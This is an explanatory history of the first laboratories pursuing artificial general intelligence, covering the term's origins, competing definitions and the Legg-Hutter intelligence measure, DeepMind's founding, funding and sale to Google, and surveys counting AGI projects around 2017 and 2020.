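# The first laboratories built to pursue artificial general intelligence, 2010 to 2020

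## What did "artificial general intelligence" mean before 2010, and who wanted to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks a human can. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and so about whether any system yet meets it. In the 2010s a few small organisations made building AGI their stated goal. The best known are DeepMind and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. The goal was unusual because nearly all AI research at the time went into narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as filtering spam or playing chess.

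The founders took up the original aim of AI research, which began in the 1950s with the goal of building general intelligence. Most researchers gave up that goal over the following decades. By the early 2000s, its supporters were mainly a small circle of researchers, writers and donors, who named it AGI. Legg belonged to that circle and probably suggested the name.

### The original aim and its failure

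In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, studying "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The participants would look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues hoped for a significant advance on one or more of these problems, which was bold for a single summer but well short of a thinking machine. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, overstate this goal when they write that McCarthy expected to succeed within a few months.

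Researchers split early over method. As *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to reproduce reasoning directly, which became known as symbolic AI, while Warren McCulloch and Frank Rosenblatt started from networks of simple units modelled on nerve cells. The symbolic side produced the first famous attempt at generality. In 1957 Simon, Newell and John Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked an operation that would reduce the difference, applied it and repeated the process. In principle the same loop could prove a theorem in logic or work out how to get three travellers across a river. In a speech that he and Newell published in 1958, Simon predicted from such work that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive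 with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

The General Problem Solver could handle small puzzles but failed on realistic problems because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If a problem offers ten choices at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A person who knows something about the subject can ignore nearly all of them, but a program with only a general procedure has to search through them.

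In Britain this difficulty cost the field much of its funding. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, had to decide which AI projects to support, so its head asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for a survey, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill's 1973 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave what he described as a lay person's view after two months of reading and conversation. He judged that methods that worked in small domains would not scale up, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. British support for AI shrank afterwards, and American agencies also cut back in the 1970s. Lighthill had spent little time on the survey, and McCarthy complained that it cited no specific papers, but the obstacle it described was real.

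Governments tried again in the 1980s. Japan ran its Fifth Generation computing project, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) lists both, along with the General Problem Solver, among the failed attempts at general intelligence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failures partly to the limited power of computers at the time.

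### The turn to narrow tasks

Researchers responded by choosing smaller problems. An expert system of the 1980s held a few hundred or a few thousand rules that programmers had collected from specialists, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". Such a program could be useful without being generally intelligent. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess.

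Voss and Jovanović argue that in narrow AI, most of the intelligence belongs to the programmer, who studies a problem, finds a trick that solves it and writes that trick into the program. Each new problem needs a programmer to find another trick, so many such successes may bring the field no closer to a machine that can find them itself. Many researchers disagreed and thought that a general system, if one were ever built, would develop from solutions to narrower problems.

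It became awkward for researchers to say they were pursuing the larger aim. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that has been kept up to date, says that "human-level AI" and similar phrases had been something of a taboo for decades and were becoming less so only between 2004 and 2007. Its author, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, had worked on a general reasoning system through those years. In the first book on AGI, the editors likewise wrote that such work had kept a very low profile among scientists. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers outside this circle, calls AGI a former "fringe area".

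The stigma is easy to explain, because funders and reviewers remembered the predictions of the 1950s, and a researcher who repeated them risked being compared with people who had been wrong. It is harder to tell how much the stigma harmed careers, because Wang and the editors had an interest in presenting themselves as outsiders, and they describe a general atmosphere rather than particular lost jobs or grants. The taboo was also not total. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a senior figure at Stanford, argued for "educable" general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. His article's title, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", suggests that he expected skepticism.

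### Machines that learn

The approach that began with McCulloch and Rosenblatt was also out of favour for long periods but later became the basis of the work at DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of its terms recur throughout the history of the labs.

A *neural network* is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and sends a signal on if the total is high enough. Suppose one unit has to tell apples from mangoes by redness and length, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has a weight of 2 for redness and −1 for length, and it outputs "apple" when the total exceeds 1. An apple with redness 0.9 and length 0.2 gives 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so the unit classifies it correctly. A reddish mango with redness 0.8 and length 0.5 gives 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the unit mistakes it for an apple. Training makes small corrections to the weights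 after such errors. If the weight for redness drops to 1.8, the mango's total falls to 0.94 and the apple's to 1.42, so the unit now classifies both correctly without anyone writing a rule about mangoes.

*Deep learning* means training networks that have many layers of units, with each layer feeding the next. In a network that recognises cats in photographs, units in the early layers typically come to respond to edges, later ones to shapes such as ears, and the last ones to whole animals. Programmers used to design these intermediate features by hand.

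*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error with a reward. For example, a program in a maze might earn a point whenever it reaches the exit. If it has turned left at one junction ten times and got out twice, and turned right ten times and got out seven times, it starts to turn right more often. It still turns left occasionally in case the early results were misleading. The method matters for general intelligence because the programmer sets the goal and the program learns how to reach it.

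*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A network with a million weights needs at least a trillion multiplications to process a million photographs once. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second takes about 17 minutes for one such pass and a little over a day for a hundred. The same training would take more than three years for a network a thousand times larger. Faster or more numerous processors can therefore make an old idea practical without any change to the idea.

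Before 2010, few people expected this combination to lead to general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe the "multi-decade neglect" of deep learning as a case where fashion and gatekeeping, more than evidence, decided what the field worked on. Advocates of AGI made much the same complaint about their own subject, though most of the paper's contributors would resist the comparison.

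### Who named it

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods atom by atom. He defined AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He did not require it to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

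Gubrud worried about what states would do. He reasoned that human beings limit weapons production because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. Machines that replaced them would remove those limits, and anyone could copy such a machine without the twenty years it takes to educate a person. Each power would then fear falling behind and have reason to begin its build-up early, or even to strike first. His warning about an arms race is the earliest known use of the term in print, and hardly anyone in AI noticed it.

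The people who made the phrase popular came up with it separately. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran small AI companies, recalled the story in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for the same thing, but Goertzel thought that phrase was insulting because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a different idea, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. "General" also had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to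 measure.

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who also contributed to the book, gives a different account. He and Jovanović write that Goertzel, Legg and Voss coined the term together. Goertzel's account is more believable because it is twelve years older and gives the credit to somebody else, whereas Voss is claiming a share for himself. In a talk summarised in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals also names only Legg, though he was Legg's colleague. Goertzel has since said that Voss took part in the reasoning behind the name. Most likely, Legg proposed the words and Voss took part in the discussion. Goertzel, Legg and Voss didn't know of Gubrud's paper, which someone pointed out to Goertzel a few years later.

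The book came out under the new title, *Artificial general intelligence*. Sources date it between 2005 and 2007, and the publisher gives 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented it as giving a name to a field that had lacked one. In their view, an explicit intention to engineer general intelligence in the short term set the field apart.

### What would count as AGI

Goertzel admitted that the new name had weak points. He wrote that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. In 2007 he and Wang clarified the idea, putting the ability to learn at its core. They wrote that an AGI need not solve every problem in every domain, but should have the potential to solve any of them "given proper experience".

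Later definitions emphasised other criteria, which an imaginary system called Clerk can illustrate. Clerk runs in a data centre and has no body. Its makers trained it on the records of every kind of office job, and in this example office jobs make up more than half of all paid work. It now keeps accounts, drafts contracts and writes software better than people do, for weeks at a time without supervision. But Clerk stopped learning when its training ended, so it does badly at a profession invented last month or a new card game until its makers train it again.

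Clerk meets the definition OpenAI published in 2018, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It fails the one the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019, which requires a system to acquire new skills efficiently and solve problems its makers never prepared it for. It also fails Gubrud's, partly because it cannot acquire knowledge and partly because office work is too small a share of the tasks he had in mind, which included managing a mine and flying an aircraft.

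A second system, Pupil, could get the opposite verdicts. It learns any new task from an hour's instruction, as a bright child might, but never gets better at it than the child would. Chollet could accept Pupil, but OpenAI's definition excludes it. Nilsson took the automation of most paid work as the sign of success but wanted researchers to reach it by building something like Pupil.

Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, tried to replace such verdicts with a measurement. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they gave it a formula:

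Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test and μ is an environment, which might be a game, a maze or a market. V is the system's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million, so simple environments count most, but no single one decides the result. Clerk and Pupil would each get a score, but the measure sets no threshold for AGI.

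The formula has two known defects. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the score exactly. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so a tester can favour a system by choosing a language that gives short descriptions to the environments where that system does well. According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of language can make any software agent optimal by this measure. This is a serious objection to the formula as a neutral measure, but a weaker one to the underlying idea that a general system does well across many different situations.

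Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who say they are working towards AGI but may want quite different machines, and that the choice between these machines depends on values as well as science. Forecasts can also vary widely with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question also covers adoption by the economy, but the 69-year gap is much larger than most disagreements about progress in AI.

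### The circle that kept the goal alive

By Wang's account, about 40 researchers attended a first workshop on AGI in 2006. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. The participants agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole, but they agreed on little else. Wang's system used a logic designed for reasoning with limited knowledge and time. Hutter had a mathematical ideal, AIXI, that chooses the best possible action in any computable environment but cannot run on any real computer. Others modelled human memory and attention, or imitated the structure of the brain. The Cyc project, much older than the conferences, had set out to write down common sense by hand, and its developers expected to need at least a million facts.

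Wang and Goertzel opened the proceedings of the 2006 workshop by replying to eight objections they often heard from critics: that AGI was impossible, that there was no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems worked better, that existing AI research already covered the subject, that it was too early, that it was all hype, that the research produced nothing, and that it was dangerous.

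Another organisation worked mainly on the last of these objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute took its name from the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. It originally set out to build such a machine. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that the machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to working out how to make it safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

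From 2006 the institute also held the Singularity Summit, a public conference where scientists, investors and futurists spoke. Kurzweil helped start it, as did Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who became one of the institute's main donors. Between meetings, discussion continued on mailing lists and blogs, including LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. The audience overlapped with older futurist groups. *Nanotech and AI*, a Foresight Institute blog post from the weeks before one of the Summits, called it a "perennial question" whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first, and recalled that people had debated it at Foresight's meetings for twenty years.

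People who wanted to build AGI and people who worried about it mixed freely. Goertzel, for example, served for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research. Both groups thought that human-level machines were possible and might come within decades, and that little else would matter as much. They also shared an argument made in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, this machine could design an even better one.

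They drew different conclusions from it. The worriers thought the step from human level to something far beyond might be too short for anyone to correct a mistake in the machine's goals, so somebody had to solve that problem before building it. Wang reports that most AGI researchers took the opposite view. They accepted that they had a responsibility and discussed safety at their meetings from the beginning, but on the evidence they had, they expected the technology to benefit humanity. Wang himself thinks that answering the open questions about safety requires faster research into AGI, and that some of the fears come from misunderstanding what such a system would be. Voss imagined a million copies of a cancer expert, all working on the disease at once.

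The main disagreement was over whether builders could learn to make such a machine safe by working on early versions of it. This would be ordinary engineering if early versions were weak and improved slowly, but if improvement were sudden, there might be no early version worth studying. Before 2010, neither side had a system on which to test its view or the money to build one. Thiel had money, and he was still backing the Summit in August 2010, when Hassabis came to San Francisco to speak at it. Hassabis was about to start DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman.

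## Why did DeepMind's founders start a company to build general intelligence?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind because they believed a machine with general intelligence could solve problems that people had failed to, and because a company could raise money for the attempt sooner than a university group. Hassabis came to the idea through games and neuroscience, Legg through mathematics, and Suleyman through charity work and politics.

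Two writers supply most of the detail about them. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, relied on 25 people, most of them anonymous, because Hassabis refused his requests for an interview. Mallaby (2026) had far more access for *The Infinity Machine*, speaking with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. This put Mallaby in a better position to learn what Hassabis intended, but it may also have made it harder for him to doubt what Hassabis told him.

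### Hassabis: games, then the brain

Hassabis grew up in north London, learned chess at four and by 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age. According to Hodson, watching himself improve made him wonder whether a computer could learn from accumulated experience, as he had. Games suited such a learner because they are self-contained and fast. A player can simulate the Battle of the Somme in minutes and try another approach after losing.

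Demis Hassabis finished school two years early and joined a games studio, Bullfrog, where he wrote *Theme Park*, an amusement park simulation that sold 15 million copies. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's book, he turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18. He studied computer science at Cambridge instead. In the summer of 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory at chess, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016.

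In 1998 Hassabis founded his own studio, Elixir. Its main project, *Republic: The Revolution*, was an intricate political simulation that proved too hard to program as he had imagined it. Elixir released a reduced version to lukewarm reviews, other games flopped, and Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005. Charles Matthews, who had mentored him in Go at Cambridge, thinks he founded Elixir simply to gain management experience. That seems a generous reading, since learning to manage doesn't require seven years or such an ambitious game. Still, Hassabis learned how to run a company, which few AI researchers knew how to do.

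He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), studying memory and imagination. One of his papers found that people with amnesia also have difficulty imagining new experiences, which suggests that the brain builds imagined scenes partly from remembered ones. The finding was attractive to someone planning an AI, because a machine that could recombine its memories might plan for situations it had never encountered. In 2018 Australian researchers questioned the results. Hodson takes this as a sign that the science behind DeepMind's approach was far from settled.

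Hassabis presented that approach at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. He rejected symbolic AI because he thought the brain's workings were too subtle to write down as rules. He also rejected attempts to copy the brain's wiring, which he compared to taking a computer apart and studying its transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He proposed copying the brain's methods instead, such as the way it seems to replay recent experiences during sleep and draw general principles from them.

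A program can do something similar. Suppose it wanders through a maze for 500 steps and finds the exit once. If it discards each step after learning from it, it learns from that success only once, but if it stores the steps and goes back over them, it can do so dozens of times. DeepMind's program for Atari video games used this technique in 2013. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described it in 1992, so although neuroscience may have drawn DeepMind's attention to a good method, AI researchers did not need brain scans to find it.

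### Suleyman: social aims and organisation

Suleyman, the son of an NHS nurse, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, later worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London, and helped found a consultancy that brought together opposing sides in social conflicts. He was not an AI researcher, but he knew how to set up an organisation and had a list of problems he wanted better tools for.

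Hassabis told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to understand and solve its hardest social problems. Hodson seems to place this conversation in Hassabis's schooldays, when Suleyman was eight at most, so it probably happened later. The two shared an ambition beyond computer science. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems.

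The mission assumes that such problems remain unsolved mainly because people are not intelligent enough. This is plausible for genomics but less so for climate change, where governments also disagree about who should pay. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, describes Hassabis's less practical hope of creating a machine that would take the place people once gave to an all-powerful god. The two motives are compatible, but an investor or a health service would find the practical one easier to support.

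### Legg: a measure of intelligence

Legg had the most exact idea of what the company would build. After working for Goertzel, he wrote his doctorate under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers had in common. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote a formula to measure it.

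Legg and Hutter took the basic set-up, an agent that acts and collects rewards, from reinforcement learning. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Chess, a job or a school exam can take the same form. Legg and Hutter limited the total reward in any environment to 1.

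The formula's weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight so that agents that prefer simple explanations would do well on average. K is an environment's complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the weight.

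Imagine that there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 5. Their weights, 2^(−K), are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32, and the measure adds up the agent's weighted rewards. An agent that scores 0.7 in all of them gets

0.7 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.03125) ≈ 0.55.

An agent that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets 0.5, slightly less than the generalist. If the generalist scored 0.6 in every environment, it would get 0.47 and rank below that agent. An agent that scores 1 only in the most complex environment gets about 0.03.

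Deep Blue is much like the last of these agents. It played superb chess but could do nothing else, and chess has a small weight in the measure because it is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. That ordering matches what people mean by general intelligence. But as the example shows, the measure favours competence in simple environments above all, so a broad agent that is mediocre in them can score lower than a narrow one.

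Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because there is no general way to find K, the length of the shortest program for an environment. A tester who has a 20-bit program for an environment can look for a shorter one by running every shorter program. Some of these will still be running after a year. They might eventually produce the right output or they might run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which. The tester can therefore show that K is at most 20 but may never learn its exact value.

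Legg kept working on this problem after starting the company. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the sum over all environments with a random sample. They generated short programs in a language of a few symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent collected. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments turn up more often and the formula's weights are no longer needed. Some programs might never stop, so they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit.

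This made the test practical, but the result still depends on the choice of programming language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The objection has some force. Simple explanations work well in number puzzles, but that is weak evidence that an agent will mostly meet simple environments in the world.

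Defining intelligence as success across many environments was probably more useful to DeepMind than measuring it with a number. Under that definition, researchers could work towards intelligence by training one program on many different games, and Hassabis had spent much of his life on games.

### Legg's forecasts and warnings

Legg also thought time was short. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. Barring something like a nuclear war, he put the most likely year at 2025 and the mean of his distribution at 2028, which was later because he allowed for a long tail of late dates. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019 some systems did some of these things well, but no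 single system clearly did all of them.

His main forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as one that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. The steady date is less impressive if he meant something more demanding by "human-level" in 2011 than he now means by minimal AGI.

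Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis ended with the observation that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a machine with enough of it would be powerful whatever its goals were. He thought that with careful preparation people might avert disaster and bring about an age of prosperity. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at perhaps 5 per cent or perhaps 50, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

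It may seem odd that he was helping to build such a machine at the time. People around the Singularity Institute often justified such work by saying that somebody would build the machine anyway, so careful people had better build it first. That argument works only if the careful group stays ahead and remains careful, and in 2010 no such group existed yet.

### A company instead of a university

Hassabis and Legg met at UCL, where both held research posts after their doctorates. A university offered too little money and time for their work. A junior academic has to teach and apply for grants, and a typical grant pays a few people for a few years. Reviewers were also still wary of general intelligence. Becoming senior enough to lead a large group could have taken Hassabis and Legg twenty years, and Legg forecast that AGI would arrive by then.

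A company could hire full-time researchers as soon as it found an investor, but investors normally want a product, and DeepMind had none. Hassabis sketched a plan to design games and fund the research with the proceeds. Few investors would have backed that plan on its commercial merits, so he needed one who wanted AGI for its own sake.

Peter Thiel was an obvious candidate. In a talk at the 2009 Summit, he had said his greatest fear about the Singularity was that it would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the next Summit, really so that he could get a minute of Thiel's time. *Book Review*, a blog post about Mallaby's book, says Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The accounts can both be true, and Legg was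 well placed to introduce Hassabis because he had known people in that circle for about a decade.

Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and believed that nobody could build a big technology company away from Silicon Valley, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The founders eventually persuaded him to let them stay in London. Staying there helped them recruit, since many of their early researchers came from Europe, which got less attention from Google and Facebook.

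DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round, including £1.4 million from Thiel. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, adds that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Accounts of DeepMind's founding give different dates because the company was first registered under another name. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* records that it was incorporated as Friars 2022 Limited on 23 September 2010 and changed its name to DeepMind on 15 November, the date Hodson gives for the official founding. Friars 2022 was probably a ready-made company that lawyers had registered for a future client, since its original director left as Hassabis took over in December. The project is older than the company, since Hassabis had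 already shown the DeepMind logo on a slide in San Francisco in August.

The filings also suggest when the money arrived. Companies House lists new shares in December 2010 and February 2011, and in April 2011 the appointment as a director of Luke Nosek, who represented Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. For most of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder among three directors. Legg and Suleyman joined the board around the turn of 2012, together with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested after the first round. A DeepMind spokesperson later told Pulse that the founders had always held a majority on the board, but they did so only from early 2012, when they had three of five seats.

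### Why they sold to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that the three founders and Tallinn resigned as directors on 24 January and that three new directors were appointed the same day, which is probably when the sale closed.

The price is less certain because Google did not disclose it. Hodson and Pulse give $600 million, and other reports give £400 million or $650 million. A pound was worth about $1.65 at the time, so £400 million was about $660 million, roughly the same as the $650 million figure. The true price may well be between $600 million and $660 million. Pulse converts its $600 million to £463 million, but it uses the weaker pound of a few years later.

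At a sale price of $600 million, Founders Fund's 27 per cent of the shares was worth about $164 million and Hassabis's 21 per cent about $126 million. Founders Fund had the largest single holding, though the three founders together had slightly more. Personal wealth is therefore one possible motive for the sale, but probably a minor one for Hassabis, who stayed to run the lab and, according to Hodson, cares about money only as a means to his life's work.

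Sources disagree about whether DeepMind needed the money from its sale to Google. Hodson writes that Hassabis did not have to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and planned to support itself with games. The LessWrong *Book review* says that DeepMind faced growing financial constraints, and that Hassabis was unenthusiastic about Google but disliked spending his time on fundraising. DeepMind could probably have continued as a small lab but not grown into a large one. It had fewer than 100 people at the sale and more than 500 a few years later. In 2015 it lost £54.3 million, mostly on staff, and at that rate its entire first funding round would have lasted about two weeks. In 2017 it lost £282 million. These losses are partly a result of the sale, since an independent DeepMind would have hired fewer people and paid them less, but it is hard to see how a sideline in games could have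 paid for research on anything like that scale.

Google also had computers, which mattered more as the networks grew, and its chief executive, Larry Page, was sympathetic. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Facebook was interested too. According to Pulse, both companies wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, and Hassabis refused. He spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google for DeepMind to stay in London, operate as a separate unit, and place any AGI it built under the control of an ethics board.

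## Which other groups were trying to build general intelligence?

DeepMind was never the only group trying to build general intelligence. By 2017 it was one of at least 70, most of which had about 15 full-time staff or fewer. The best counts come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank that studies threats to civilisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 across 37 countries.

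### How the surveys counted

According to GCRI, Baum's sources for the first survey included the web, 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal and seven years of AGI conference proceedings. For the second, the researchers added reader suggestions, the company database Crunchbase and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The 2020 list includes projects that were working towards AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence and had shown some sign of activity, even just a blog post, in the previous three years. It therefore includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber had shut down that year. It leaves out 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little work on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some of these projects used the term to attract attention.

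The rise from 45 to 72 came almost entirely from better searching. Of the 39 projects that first appeared in 2020, 24 already existed in 2017, but the first survey had missed them. Adding those 24 and one newly found project that had stopped by 2020 brings the 2017 count to 70. Thirteen of the 70 then stopped, and 15 new ones started.

The researchers' most important rule was to leave out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the field would look very different if AGI could come from deep learning. This exclusion now looks like the surveys' main weakness, since the most general systems of 2026 are deep neural networks.

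### What the groups had in common

The table compares the 2020 projects with the corrected list for 2017. Some projects belong to two kinds of institution or have more than one stated goal.

| | 2017 (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institutions | 21 | 15 |
| Companies with public shares | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofits | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 3 |
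| No institution | 4 | 7 |
| Goal: benefit humanity | 33 | 38 |
| Goal: advance knowledge | 28 | 26 |
| Goal: profit | 4 | 3 |
| Some code openly available | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 9 |
| Active on safety | 16 | 18 |
| About 5 full-time staff or fewer | 28 | 30 |
| About 50 full-time staff or more | 4 | 4 |

In 2020 the United States led 32 of the projects, China five and Britain four. American and Chinese groups worked together on six, which hardly suggests that the two countries were competing at that point. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-led attempts to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. They were more than a hundred times the size of the smallest projects, which were each one person's hobby.

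The nine military connections were mostly grants for basic research. An exception was Cyc, the project to write down common sense by hand, whose developers had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any military wanted AGI for strategic advantage, but they used only public information, so they would have missed a secret programme.

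The figures for goals are also doubtful because they rely on public statements. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to companies, and the researchers warned that many companies presumably wanted profit anyway. Their count of projects active on safety is generous too. It includes Cyc because a partner company's website promised that experts could check the system's reasoning. Even so, the researchers could find no position on safety for 38 of the 72 projects.

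GCRI describes three clusters in the 2020 results. The first is companies that work on safety and say they want to benefit humanity, including DeepMind. The other two, academic projects meant to advance knowledge and small private companies with assorted goals, do no visible work on safety. Soar, a typical academic project, began in 1981 and now belongs to the University of Michigan. Its researchers want one program to have all the basic abilities behind human thought. The contrast between companies and universities may partly reflect publicity, since a company promoting AGI to investors and the public has more reason to describe its good intentions than a professor with a few students.

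### A mind designed by hand

Ben Goertzel, who had edited the first book on AGI, started OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source project, with early support from the Singularity Institute. Grants, volunteers and companies that wanted particular applications kept it going. OpenCog's list of "side quests" includes robots, financial systems, genomics and a virtual dog that plays fetch. Another of Goertzel's organisations, SingularityNET, became an important backer after it raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency.

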